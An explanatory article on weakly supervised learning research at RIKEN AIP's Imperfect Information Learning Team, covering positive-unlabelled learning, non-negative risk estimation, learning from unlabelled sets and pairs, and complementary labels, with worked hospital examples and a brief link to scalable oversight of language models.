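# Weakly supervised learning from noisy and incomplete labels at RIKEN AIP

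## Imperfect labels and the RIKEN team that studies them

Weakly supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models on data whose labels are missing, incomplete or wrong. Much of its theory from the past decade comes from the Imperfect Information Learning Team, led by the computer scientist Masashi Sugiyama, and its many outside collaborators. The team is part of the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) in Tokyo, which belongs to RIKEN, a large public research institute in Japan. It developed most of its methods for classification and has recently begun to work on language models, where the people who supply the training signal cannot always tell a good answer from a bad one.

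### Classifiers, loss and risk

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Such software is a classifier, a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (here the image) and returns one of a fixed set of classes (here "pneumonia" or "healthy"). To build it, engineers choose a flexible family of functions, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and collect X-rays for which doctors have established the correct class $y$, called the clean label. An optimization procedure then adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs agree with the clean labels.

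The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures agreement between the output and the label, and is small when they agree and large when they don't. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. It changes only in jumps, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the network. Training therefore normally uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows steeply when the network puts high confidence in the wrong class.

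The hospital cares about next year's patients, whom nobody has X-rayed yet. The quantity it wants to make small is therefore the risk, the expected loss over the whole population,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

which under the zero-one loss is just the error rate. Since nobody has the whole population, engineers compute the average over the $n$ labelled examples at hand,

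$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and look for the $f$ that makes this average smallest. The procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimization. It is also the frame for most of the team's theory: among the publications on RIKEN's *Imperfect Information Learning Team* page is a 2022 textbook by Sugiyama and five colleagues, *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision*, with "An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach" as its subtitle.

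This literature often describes an estimator as unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true quantity. For a classifier with a true error rate of 8%, one sample of 1,000 clean-labelled X-rays might give 7% and another 9%, but the average over many samples would be 8%. This guarantee holds only if the classifier was chosen before looking at the data. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same 1,000 images makes the winner's estimated error rate too low on average, because the choice partly reflects luck. A large enough network can drive its training loss to zero by memorizing every training image, while its risk, the expected loss on new images, stays well above zero.

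An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true quantity as the sample grows, and a learning method is called consistent if the classifier it produces approaches the best one available. Consistency and unbiasedness do not imply each other. An unbiased estimator can vary widely on small samples, and a consistent one can be biased at every finite sample size, as long as the bias shrinks toward zero. Several of the methods below deliberately give up unbiasedness but keep consistency.

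### Three ways for a label to fall short

Clean labels are expensive and slow to collect, and privacy can make them unavailable. Some labels are missing, as when a hospital's archive holds confirmed pneumonia cases and undiagnosed X-rays but no confirmed healthy lungs. Others are partial, as when a radiologist choosing among five lung diseases can only narrow an image down to two or rule one out. Labels can also be wrong, because a tired or untrained reader made a mistake or because a program pulled the diagnosis from billing records. RIKEN AIP's page for the team's code puts missing and partial labels under "weakly supervised learning" and wrong ones under "label-noise learning". In both cases, the goal is the same as with clean data, which is to train a classifier that predicts the true class of a new example.

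The hospital cannot compute $\hat{R}(f)$ directly in any of these cases, because it lacks the clean labels $y$. The usual solution is to rewrite the risk in terms of the available data, which always requires an assumption about how the labels became imperfect. A small calculation with wrong labels shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

Say the reader mislabels 20% of the X-rays purely at random, whatever the image shows. A classifier with true error rate $R$ disagrees with the reader in two situations: it is right and the label is wrong, or it is wrong and the label is right. The rate of disagreement is therefore

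$$\tilde{R} = 0.2\,(1 - R) + 0.8\,R = 0.2 + 0.6\,R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{\tilde{R} - 0.2}{0.6}.$$

If a classifier disagrees with the bad labels 26% of the time, its true error rate is 10%. The right-hand formula, applied to the disagreement rate in a sample, is an unbiased risk estimator that needs no clean labels. The perfect classifier has the lowest disagreement rate (20%), so with enough images the hospital could train on the bad labels and still get the right classifier. However, dividing by 0.6 increases the sampling error by about two thirds, and a small sample can give an impossible estimate, such as an error rate of minus 5% from 17 disagreements in 100 images.

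The wrong labels, still 20% of the total, could instead all be on faint cases of pneumonia, which the reader always calls healthy. The perfect classifier would still disagree with the reader on 20% of images. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the reader would disagree on none, so the formula would put its error rate at minus 33%, lower than the perfect classifier's, although its true error rate is 20%. Training would pick the classifier that copies the reader, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce that choice. A hospital that did not already know the 20% figure would probably take the perfect agreement as a sign that its labels were clean.

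Each of the team's methods relies on an assumption of this sort. Positive-unlabeled learning, which handles the archive without confirmed healthy lungs, normally treats the confirmed cases as a random draw from all cases. Methods for labels that rule out a class require some knowledge of which class the annotator tends to name. Transition-matrix methods, in their basic form, assume that the chance of a mistake depends on the true class but not on the individual image, which isn't true of the faint X-rays. Co-teaching, where two networks select training examples for each other, relies on networks fitting correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. The team knows that these assumptions are strong. Its code page has a separate heading for noise that depends on the individual example, with papers from 2020 onwards, and the title of a 2024 paper on complementary labels refers to a "more practical"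 setting.

### RIKEN AIP

According to a July 2025 RIKEN AIP pamphlet, RIKEN opened the centre in April 2016 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), as the research base of a ten-year programme on artificial intelligence, big data, the Internet of Things and cybersecurity. According to RIKEN AIP's *About AIP*, full operation began in fiscal 2017, when the office in Tokyo's Nihonbashi district opened. Sugiyama has been director from the beginning and has also been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014.

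MEXT justified the programme partly by saying that existing AI could not cope with highly complex and incomplete data, according to its annual review sheet, *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023). The sheet lists an initial budget of 3,249 million yen for each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023. Actual spending in fiscal 2022, including money carried over from the previous year, was about 3,615 million yen, nearly half of it on salaries.

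The programme ended in March 2026, but the centre continued. Since April it has had three new research groups: Mathematical Intelligence, for the theory and reliability of machine learning; Domain Intelligence, for AI for particular sciences and industries; and Physical Intelligence, for robots and other systems that act in the real world. They replace an older division into generic technology, goal-oriented technology and AI in society. Sugiyama now heads the centre, the Mathematical Intelligence Group and, within that group, the Imperfect Information Learning Team. The group also includes the AI Safety and Reliability Unit, led by Hiromi Arai. RIKEN AIP's pamphlet on the new structure lists privacy and fairness as examples of the unit's work, but does not mention people overseeing systems more capable than themselves.

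RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2026) reports that the centre had more than 40 teams by the end of March 2026. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 46 of the centre's papers in 2025. The director's ten-year review for the ministry, *理研AIPセンター 10年の振り返りと今後の方向性* (Sugiyama, 2026), compares such figures with the 8 papers that all of Japan had accepted there in 2015. The conference grew enormously over that decade, so the comparison somewhat overstates the centre's achievement.

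### The team and its network

In the 2025 pamphlet, the team describes itself as developing algorithms for accurate learning "from limited information", with applications from basic science to business. By April 2026, it had changed the phrase to "from imperfect information" and added building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to their own uses, to the list of applications.

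The team's listed membership varies by date and by website. RIKEN AIP's poster for its symposium on 13 March 2026 lists eight people: Sugiyama, the senior research scientist Gang Niu, the research scientist Takashi Ishida, and the postdoctoral researchers Wei Wang, Zhen-Yu Zhang, Okan Koc, Ming-Kun Xie and Xinqiang Cai. In June 2026, RIKEN AIP's member list omitted Zhang, Cai, and both Niu and Ishida, who co-authored the 2022 textbook. It included Minh Ha Quang, who directed his own team until the reorganization, and the newcomers Andong Wang and Qizhou Wang. In August, RIKEN's main site still listed all four of the missing researchers as core members. One of the two lists is presumably out of date, so it is unclear whether any of the four has left.

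Both lists show far more visitors than staff. In June the team had seven researchers on its staff, counting Sugiyama, and sixteen visiting scientists. Visitors also outnumber staff across the centre. Sugiyama (2024), in *センター全体の概要*, counted 137 full-time researchers and 284 visiting ones in December 2023. The team's code page lists three "strategic partners": a laboratory at the University of Tokyo that Sugiyama leads, Bo Han's group at Hong Kong Baptist University and Tongliang Liu's at the University of Sydney. By March 2026, 224 full-time employees on fixed terms had left the centre. Sugiyama reports that some of them now teach at universities including Queensland, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast University in China. The centre has also held joint workshops with universities including Hong Kong Baptist, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing in 2024 and Sydney and Melbourne in 2025.

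The papers are therefore only loosely "RIKEN" work. The March 2026 poster presents one paper on biased annotations as the team's own, but only two of its ten authors are on the poster's list of members. Much of the work described below is also joint, so it should not all be credited to the team.

### From classification to language models

The code page, whose entries run to 2024, is still mostly about classification. Its oldest paper on positive-unlabeled learning dates from 2014, two years before the centre existed. But only three of the fourteen papers on the March 2026 poster are listed under weakly supervised learning, and one of those is a benchmark that tests existing partial-label algorithms under realistic conditions. The other eleven cover reinforcement learning, online learning (where data arrive in a stream and may change over time) and the theory of parallel computation.

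Some of the older ideas also apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions without being given the correct action. Nishimori and colleagues (2025) treat the case where a robot's logged experience comes from several environments and only a small part of it is labeled as coming from the environment of interest. They train a positive-unlabeled classifier on the labeled part and the rest, then use it to find more relevant experience in the unlabeled data. Tang and colleagues (2025) treat a problem of missing labels in which a single reward is given for a whole sequence of actions and has to be divided among the individual steps.

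Two papers on the poster concern the alignment of language models, which means training them to act as people intend. Both start from human preferences, judgments about which of two answers is better. Lodkaew and colleagues (2025) adjust the training for cases where a model meets different prompts or preferences in use than it met in its data. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human, as the language model's answers drift away from those that people originally judged. Both papers use importance weighting, a technique from the study of distribution shift that weights data from one distribution to stand in for data from another. Neither applies the methods developed for missing, partial and wrong labels. Sugiyama's May 2026 review lists applying weakly supervised learning theory to the post-training of foundation models among the centre's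 plans. Post-training is the stage after the initial training on bulk text, when developers shape a model's behaviour, often using human judgments.

That plan leads to two open problems in AI alignment. The first is scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people evaluate and train AI systems on tasks whose results they cannot fully check, such as writing a very long proof. People's judgments of this work are also labels, and an unknown share of them is wrong.

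Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Researchers study it as an analogy for a future in which humans supervise AI models more capable than they are.

Both problems involve training a capable system on unreliable labels, which is what the RIKEN methods are for. But a judge who is out of their depth probably makes far more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones, and in the same direction each time, so the errors may be much more like those on the faint X-rays than like random slips. We therefore need to know which assumption about the errors each method depends on, and whether that assumption still holds when the method is used to supervise advanced AI instead of to learn from image labels.

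## Learning without negative examples

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier when only one class has labels. In the hospital archive, the confirmed pneumonia cases are the positives and the large pool of undiagnosed X-rays is unlabeled. Such data arise wherever a "yes" is easier to confirm than a "no". Search engines, for instance, log clicks automatically. A click suggests that a result was relevant, but a result without one may just have been too far down the page. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (Niu, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) therefore counts click logs as PU data.

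The simplest approach is to call the whole pool healthy and train as usual, but this teaches the classifier to label sick patients healthy. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes two older remedies. One uses a heuristic to pick out probable negatives and trains on those, so the results depend heavily on the heuristic. The other treats the whole pool as negatives but gives them smaller weights, and finding good weights takes a lot of computation. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014) avoided both problems by rewriting the risk so that it can be estimated without negative examples.

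### Rewriting the risk

Let $\pi$ be the class prior, the share of positives in the population. The risk of a classifier $f$ then splits into a part from positives and a part from negatives:

$$R(f) = \pi R_p^{+}(f) + (1-\pi) R_n^{-}(f).$$

Here $R_p^{+}$ is the average loss on positives when they are labeled "positive", and $R_n^{-}$ is the average loss on negatives when they are labeled "negative". The hospital can estimate $R_p^{+}$ from its confirmed cases, but it cannot estimate $R_n^{-}$ directly because it has no confirmed negatives.

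It does have the pool, which is a mixture of positives and negatives in the proportions $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. Suppose the hospital scores every image in the pool as if it were negative. The resulting loss $R_u^{-}$ mixes in the same proportions:

$$R_u^{-}(f) = \pi R_p^{-}(f) + (1-\pi) R_n^{-}(f),$$

where $R_p^{-}$ is the loss on positives scored, wrongly, as negatives. The confirmed cases supply $R_p^{-}$ too, since the hospital can score them with either answer. Moving that term to the other side gives the missing part,

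$$(1-\pi) R_n^{-}(f) = R_u^{-}(f) - \pi R_p^{-}(f),$$

and therefore

$$R(f) = \pi R_p^{+}(f) - \pi R_p^{-}(f) + R_u^{-}(f).$$

Replacing each term by its average over the data at hand gives an unbiased risk estimator that never touches a labelled negative.

For a numerical example, take a prior of 0.4 and a classifier that says "positive" for 90% of the confirmed cases and 42% of the pool. Under the zero-one loss, $R_p^{+}=0.1$, $R_p^{-}=0.9$ and $R_u^{-}=0.42$, so the estimated risk is

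$$0.4 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.42 = 0.04 - 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.10.$$

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people in the pool, 400 have pneumonia. If the classifier flags them at the same rate as the confirmed cases, it flags 360 and misses 40. It flags 420 people in all, so the other 60 are healthy. The 40 misses and 60 false alarms make 100 errors in 1,000.

### When the estimate goes below zero

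Unbiasedness does not prevent overfitting, because training searches for whichever classifier makes the estimate smallest. A flexible network can make it small by memorizing the confirmed images and calling most other images healthy. Suppose that after more training the network still flags 90% of the confirmed cases but only 30% of the pool. The negative part of the risk is now $0.30 - 0.36 = -0.06$, which is impossible for a true risk, as it would mean false alarms for minus 60 healthy people. The total estimate is −0.02. This happens because the network no longer treats the sick patients in the pool like the confirmed ones. If it did, it would flag 360 of them, but it flags only 300 people in total.

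Nothing stops the training at that point. A network that flags every confirmed case and nobody in the pool has an estimated risk of −0.4, while the perfect classifier's estimate is 0. On new patients, the first network misses every case of pneumonia, so its true error rate is 40%. Cross-entropy makes the problem worse because it has no upper limit, so the network can push $-\pi R_p^{-}$ towards minus infinity by growing more confident about the confirmed cases.

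Kiryo and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with even digits as positives and odd ones as negatives. They gave the PU learner 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images, and gave an ordinary learner 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. The network was small by modern standards, with one hidden layer of 100 units, but it had about 500 times as many parameters as the ordinary learner had examples. The PU learner's training risk fell below zero. Its risk on test images started lower than the ordinary learner's and finished higher. The problem did not occur with a linear model on the same data.

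Their remedy is to stop the negative part at zero:

$$\tilde{R}(f) = \pi \hat{R}_p^{+}(f) + \max\left\{0,\; \hat{R}_u^{-}(f) - \pi \hat{R}_p^{-}(f)\right\}.$$

In the example, the correction raises the estimate from −0.02 to 0.04, which is probably still too low. It removes the reward for further overfitting but does not recover the true risk of an overfitted network.

The training algorithm computes the negative part separately for each mini-batch, a small random portion of the data. If the value is zero or more, the algorithm takes a normal step to lower the whole estimate. If it is below zero, the algorithm ignores the positive part and takes a step that raises the negative part, so that the network partly unlearns the batch. Following the formula alone would only lower the positive part, because a maximum stuck at zero has no slope. One setting, $\beta$, fixes how far below zero a batch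 may fall before the step is reversed, and another, $\gamma$, scales the reversed step. The experiments used $\beta=0$ (no tolerance) and $\gamma=1$ (a full step). A large enough $\beta$ brings back the unbiased method. Kiryo and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with the sigmoid loss, which stays between 0 and 1 and always has some slope.

The correction biases the estimate upward, because the corrected value is never below the unbiased one and is sometimes above it. For a fixed classifier that makes some errors on negatives, this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow. For the classifier with 10% error, the true negative part is 0.06. With 100 confirmed cases and 59,900 unlabelled images, the chance that its sample value falls below zero is at most about 1%, according to the kind of inequality that Kiryo and colleagues use. With 1,000 confirmed cases, the bound is almost zero.

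The corrected estimate is still consistent. It approaches the true risk as fast as the unbiased one does, and the trained classifier approaches the best one in its family. The guarantee for the classifier requires a family of limited complexity, though, and Kiryo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become trivial for models that can fit anything. The evidence for the correction in large networks is therefore mostly experimental.

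### The experiments and a rerun

The main tests in 2017 used four data sets: MNIST again, the 400,000-example set epsilon, the forum posts of 20 Newsgroups, and CIFAR-10's small photographs, with vehicles as positives and animals as negatives. The networks had 5 to 13 layers, and the priors ranged from 0.40 to 0.50. Both PU methods were trained with 1,000 labelled positives and the entire training set as unlabelled data. Over ten random draws of the data, the unbiased method overfitted on all four sets, while the non-negative method did not overfit on any. The non-negative method also beat ordinary learning on three sets and roughly tied with it on 20 Newsgroups.

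That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary learner had the same 1,000 positives but only a few hundred negatives, from 250 on epsilon to about 560 on CIFAR-10. Kiryo and colleagues set these numbers with a formula that gave PU learning a fair chance of outperforming the ordinary learner.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2020) at Fudan University reran the comparison in *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning*, using a larger network and five data sets and hiding 20%, 30%, 40% or 80% of the positives in the unlabelled pool. The unbiased estimator was more accurate than the non-negative one in 16 of the 20 settings. With 20% hidden, it reached 85.3% against 83.7% on CIFAR-10, and 86.0% against 76.8% on the newsgroups, where the non-negative estimator also varied a lot from run to run. This is probably because more labels were available. On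 CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues left between 6,000 and 24,000 positives labelled, which a network cannot memorize as easily as 1,000. The non-negative estimator did better mainly on USPS, the smallest of the image sets, where only one digit in ten was positive. Unlike in the original experiment, Xie and colleagues removed the labelled positives from the pool, which lowers its share of positives and biases both estimators unless the prior is adjusted. Still, the correction seems to be a safeguard for when positives are scarce rather than a general improvement.

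### When PU learning can beat ordinary learning

It sounds odd that a learner without negatives could beat one that has them. The explanation is that a few negatives are a poor sample. An ordinary learner with $n_-$ labelled negatives estimates the negative part of the risk with a sampling error of the order $(1-\pi)/\sqrt{n_-}$. The PU learner estimates the same quantity indirectly, from $n_+$ positives and $n_u$ unlabelled examples, with an error of the order $\pi/\sqrt{n_+} + 1/\sqrt{n_u}$. Niu and colleagues turned this into a comparison of two upper bounds on the excess risk of the trained classifier, and showed that the PU bound is the tighter one exactly when

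$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}}.$$

At the earlier prior of 0.4, a hospital with 1,000 confirmed cases and 100 confirmed healthy lungs would need about 450 unlabelled images for the PU bound to be the tighter one. With 1,000 healthy lungs, it would need more than 25,000. PU learning does better when positives are rare or labelled negatives are scarce. In ordinary supervised data, where the labelled examples follow the population's proportions, the condition is hard to meet and takes about 25 unlabelled examples for every labelled positive.

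With unlimited unlabelled data, either PU learning or its mirror image, which uses negative and unlabelled data, has a tighter bound than ordinary learning, except when $\pi$, $n_+$ and $n_-$ make the bounds exactly equal. A hospital that gets poor results from PU learning can therefore use these three values to work out whether more unlabelled data would help or it should switch to learning from negative and unlabelled data.

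The result requires a known class prior, a symmetric loss, and a model family whose complexity shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, a condition that fails for the overfitting networks above. A loss is symmetric if an output's loss under "positive" and its loss under "negative" add up to 1, as they do for the zero-one and sigmoid losses but not for cross-entropy. The result also compares only upper bounds on the error, and the method with the lower bound may not have the lower error. Niu and colleagues defend the comparison because they proved all the bounds by the same technique, and their experiments support it. In one experiment, they drew 45 positives and 5 negatives from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with a prior of 0.5. By the formula, PU learning should overtake ordinary supervised learning at 45 unlabelled points. Across 100 repetitions, the error curves crossed close to the predicted positions.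 Results on nine benchmark datasets were similar, but all used simple models and 30 labelled examples.

### The class prior

Every formula so far contains the class prior $\pi$, which PU data alone do not determine. Suppose 40% of the pool has pneumonia and 60% is healthy. The pool would look the same if 30% had pneumonia and 70% were healthy, provided that one healthy patient in seven had lungs that look just like pneumonia. The two cases cannot be distinguished, however many X-rays are collected. Methods that estimate the prior from positive and unlabelled data have to rule out the second case by assuming, for instance, that some kinds of image occur only among the sick. Kiryo and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, treat the prior as known in their theory and refer to such methods for estimating it in practice.

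A wrong prior changes both the estimated risk and the trained classifier. In the example with 90% and 42%, using a prior of 0.32 instead of 0.4 raises the estimated error from 10% to 16.4%. With unlimited data and the zero-one loss, minimizing the unbiased estimate with a wrong prior $\pi'$ gives a classifier that predicts pneumonia wherever its probability exceeds $\pi/(2\pi')$, instead of the correct threshold of one half. A prior 20% too low raises the threshold to 62.5%, and one 20% too high lowers it to about 42%. At half the true prior, the threshold reaches 100% and the classifier predicts pneumonia for no one.

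Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative method with priors from 20% too low to 20% too high. On MNIST, any error worsened the results, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three datasets, the best prior was too high, by 10% on epsilon and the newsgroups and by 20% on CIFAR-10. They suspect that a larger prior triggers the correction at zero more often, and that the reduction in overfitting outweighs the harm from the wrong prior. The effect of a wrong prior depends on the method, however. Xie and colleagues propose a different loss, which pulls the average prediction over the unlabelled part of a batch towards the expected share of positives. On a set of house-number photographs with 80% of the positives hidden, it scored 86.0% with the correct share, 82.8% with a share 10% too high and 87.6% with one 10% too low.

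### Easy positives and rare positives

The rewriting also uses the confirmed cases to represent the sick patients in the pool, so they must be a random sample of all cases. Real archives seldom satisfy this. If half of all pneumonia cases are obvious, half are faint, and doctors only confirm the obvious ones, then a classifier that flags only the obvious cases flags 100% of the confirmed cases and 20% of the pool. Its estimated risk is $0 - 0.4 + 0.2 = -0.2$, but its true error rate is 20%. The perfect classifier's estimated risk is 0, so the unbiased method picks the worse classifier. The non-negative method scores both at 0 and cannot choose between them. A hospital that estimated the prior from the same data would probably get 0.2, which would fit the data and give the hospital no reason to look for the faint cases.

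*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) gives a general formula for this bias. It equals the class prior times the covariance, across positives, between a positive's relative chance of being labeled and the difference between its losses when treated as positive and as negative. The covariance is zero if every positive is equally likely to be labeled, but generally not otherwise. Because the bias comes from how the labels arose, changing the loss function cannot remove it.

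The paper mostly addresses another weakness, rare positives. If 1% of reports are fraudulent, a classifier that approves all of them is 99% accurate, and the few positives a learner sees contribute almost nothing to the risk. The paper therefore puts the focal loss into the non-negative estimator. The focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The paper uses $\gamma=3$, which reduces the loss of an example at $p=0.9$ to a thousandth and that of an example at $p=0.5$ to an eighth, so training concentrates on the hard cases. The estimator then estimates this reweighted loss instead of the error rate.

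Zavitsanos and Paliouras used 14 tabular data sets with between 1% and 14% positives, and hid the labels of a quarter, half or three quarters of those positives. In a five-layer network, the unbiased and non-negative estimators had a ROC-AUC (the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative) of 0.52 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The focal version reached about 0.6. In boosted decision trees, the two older estimators scored 0.75 to 0.86, not far from the 0.90 of the same trees trained with every label. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from using untuned networks on tables of at most 5,000 rows, rather than from the estimators.

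On the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily, the focal trees scored 0.52 and the non-negative trees 0.43 with a quarter of the positives labelled. A random forest built for PU data did as well as the focal trees. When Zavitsanos and Paliouras made positives that resemble negatives less likely to be labelled, the focal trees' score fell only to 0.50, while the forest's fell to 0.45. This test is milder than the situation at the hospital, which had no confirmed faint cases.

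They also tried detecting accounting misstatements in the annual reports of American companies, using 47,086 company-years with about 1% positives. Because misstatements come to light with a delay, they removed the labels that nobody would have known at the time, roughly 40% of the positives. Each model could flag only as many reports as there were misstatements. A network that treated all unlabeled reports as honest found 17.6% of the misstatements. The same type of network with the focal PU estimator found 19.1%, and the trees found just under 20%.

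### How little information is enough

PU learning needs no labelled negatives, but Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that a single unlabelled set is not enough without labelled positives, even when the class prior is known. If 40% of the people in a pool are sick and a classifier flags 42% of the pool, it may be flagging 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, for an error rate of 10%. It may also be flagging 42% of each group at random, for an error rate of 48%. The unlabelled pool is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

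Two unlabelled sets are enough if they have different class priors and the hospital knows them. Say that 60% of the patients on an emergency ward have pneumonia and 10% of those in a screening programme, and that the classifier flags 58% of the former and 18% of the latter. If it flags a share $t$ of the sick and $s$ of the healthy, then

$$0.6\,t + 0.4\,s = 0.58 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,t + 0.9\,s = 0.18,$$

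which gives $t=0.9$ and $s=0.1$. In a population with a prior of 0.4 the error rate is again 10%, and nobody has diagnosed a single patient. Lu and colleagues solved the general case for an arbitrary classifier and loss. With priors $\theta > \theta'$ in the two sets and $\pi$ in the population of interest, the loss of calling an example positive gets the weight $(1-\theta')\pi/(\theta-\theta')$ in the first set and $-(1-\theta)\pi/(\theta-\theta')$ in the second. The loss of calling it negative gets $-\theta'(1-\pi)/(\theta-\theta')$ and $\theta(1-\pi)/(\theta-\theta')$. Setting $\theta=1$ and $\theta'=\pi$ turns this into the PU formula. The method therefore runs on three numbers, the two training priors and the target prior. It can also tune and compare models on unlabelled data alone.

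If the two sets contain 45% and 40% positives, every weight involves dividing by the difference, 0.05, which magnifies the sampling noise. The negative weights also allow the same impossible estimates as before. The method assumes that sick patients look alike in both sets, and that healthy ones do too. Emergency patients are presumably sicker than people in a screening programme, in which case the equations no longer hold. Lu and colleagues trained several deep networks this way and report better results than earlier methods for learning from two unlabelled sets.

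Pairs of examples can supply the two sets indirectly. *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (Bao, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) trains a classifier on unlabelled data and pairs known to belong to the same class, though which class is unknown. The motivating case is that people may refuse to state their religion or politics but agree to say whose beliefs they share. Two random examples are both positive with probability $\pi^2$ and both negative with probability $(1-\pi)^2$, so positives make up $\pi^2/(\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2)$ of the members of similar pairs. At a prior of 0.4 that is 31%, so the pairs can be treated as a second unlabelled set with a different prior. Putting 0.31 and 0.4 into the weights of Lu and colleagues reproduces the risk formula that Bao and colleagues had derived separately. That formula fails at a prior of exactly one half because similar pairs are then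 half positive too, which gives both sets the same prior.

*Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization* (Shimada, Bao and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to pairs known to differ in class. Each such pair contains one positive and one negative, so half of the examples in these pairs are positive whatever the class prior.

| Data | Positives in one set | Positives in the other | No use when |
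|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and unlabelled data | 100% | $\pi$ | every example is positive |
| Two unlabelled sets | $\theta$ | $\theta'$ | $\theta = \theta'$ |
| Similar pairs and unlabelled data | $\pi^2/(\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2)$ | $\pi$ | $\pi = 1/2$ |
| Dissimilar pairs and unlabelled data | 50% | $\pi$ | $\pi = 1/2$ |

Another limit of pairs is that knowing two people share a belief doesn't tell us which belief it is. Bao and colleagues can estimate the size of the larger class from pairs and unlabelled data, and use it to separate the two groups, but they need to know which class is larger to name the groups.

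Positive-confidence data, which the team has also studied, dispense with the second set altogether. The hospital has only confirmed cases, but for each one a doctor states the probability $r(x)$ that a patient with such an image has pneumonia. Among patients whose images look like $x$, there are $(1-r(x))/r(x)$ healthy ones for every sick one, so each confirmed case can stand in for the healthy patients who resemble it:

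$$R(f) = \pi\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ell(f(x),+1) + \frac{1-r(x)}{r(x)}\,\ell(f(x),-1)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over positives. The prior is now only a constant in front, and training can ignore it. A confirmed case with a confidence of 80% counts as one positive and a quarter of a negative. The method has no way to represent healthy lungs that look like nobody's pneumonia, and it depends heavily on the doctor's sense of probability. Saying 90% where 80% is right cuts the weight of the missing negatives by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.11.

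## Learning from labels that rule classes out

A complementary label names one class that an example does not belong to. With two classes it is as informative as a clean label, since "not healthy" means "sick". With more classes it gives less information but is easier to provide. Suppose volunteers sort photographs from a forest camera into cats, lynxes, foxes and badgers. A volunteer has to distinguish a lynx from the other three species to label it "lynx", but only has to compare it with a cat to label it "not a cat".

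In *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017), Ishida, Niu and colleagues showed that an ordinary classifier can be trained from labels that only name a class an example does not belong to. They had in mind crowdsourcing, where workers spend time searching a long list for the right class, and private questions. Someone who does not want to answer a question about their mental health may still agree to name one answer that is wrong for them.

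A complementary label carries less information than a clean one. If the four species are equally common, a clean label carries 2 bits and a randomly chosen complementary label carries 0.42 bits, about a fifth as much. With ten equally common classes, a clean label carries about 22 times as much information as a complementary one, and with a hundred, about 460 times as much.

### The uniform assumption

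A classifier trained directly on these labels would learn which species volunteers tend to rule out. To get from there to the true species, one has to know how the ruled-out class came about. Ishida and colleagues assume that every wrong class is equally likely to be named. For $K$ classes, the chance of seeing a photo $x$ with the label "not $\bar y$" is then

$$\bar p(x, \bar y) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq \bar y} p(x, y).$$

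A questionnaire can guarantee this. The computer picks a species at random and asks, "Is this a fox?" If the volunteer says no, the photo is labeled "not a fox". If the volunteer says yes, which happens on average once in $K$ questions, the photo gets a clean label. Training can use both kinds of label. As long as volunteers answer correctly, the assumption depends only on how the computer picks the questions. It is therefore much safer than the random-sample assumption of PU learning, which depends on which patients doctors happened to diagnose.

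### Rewriting the risk

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that photo $x$ shows class $k$. Under the uniform assumption, the probability of the label "not $k$" is $\bar\eta_k(x) = (1-\eta_k(x))/(K-1)$. Solving for the unknown part gives

$$\eta_k(x) = 1 - (K-1)\,\bar\eta_k(x).$$

The expected loss on photo $x$ is $\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\ell(f(x),k)$. Putting the last formula into this sum and averaging over photos turns the risk into

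$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\bar y)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f(x),k) - (K-1)\,\ell(f(x),\bar y)\Big].$$

For each photo, training adds up the losses for all $K$ possible answers and subtracts $K-1$ times the loss for the answer that the label rules out. This formula works for any loss and any model, and comes from *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018). The unbiased estimate in the 2017 paper worked only for losses with a certain symmetry, which excludes cross-entropy.

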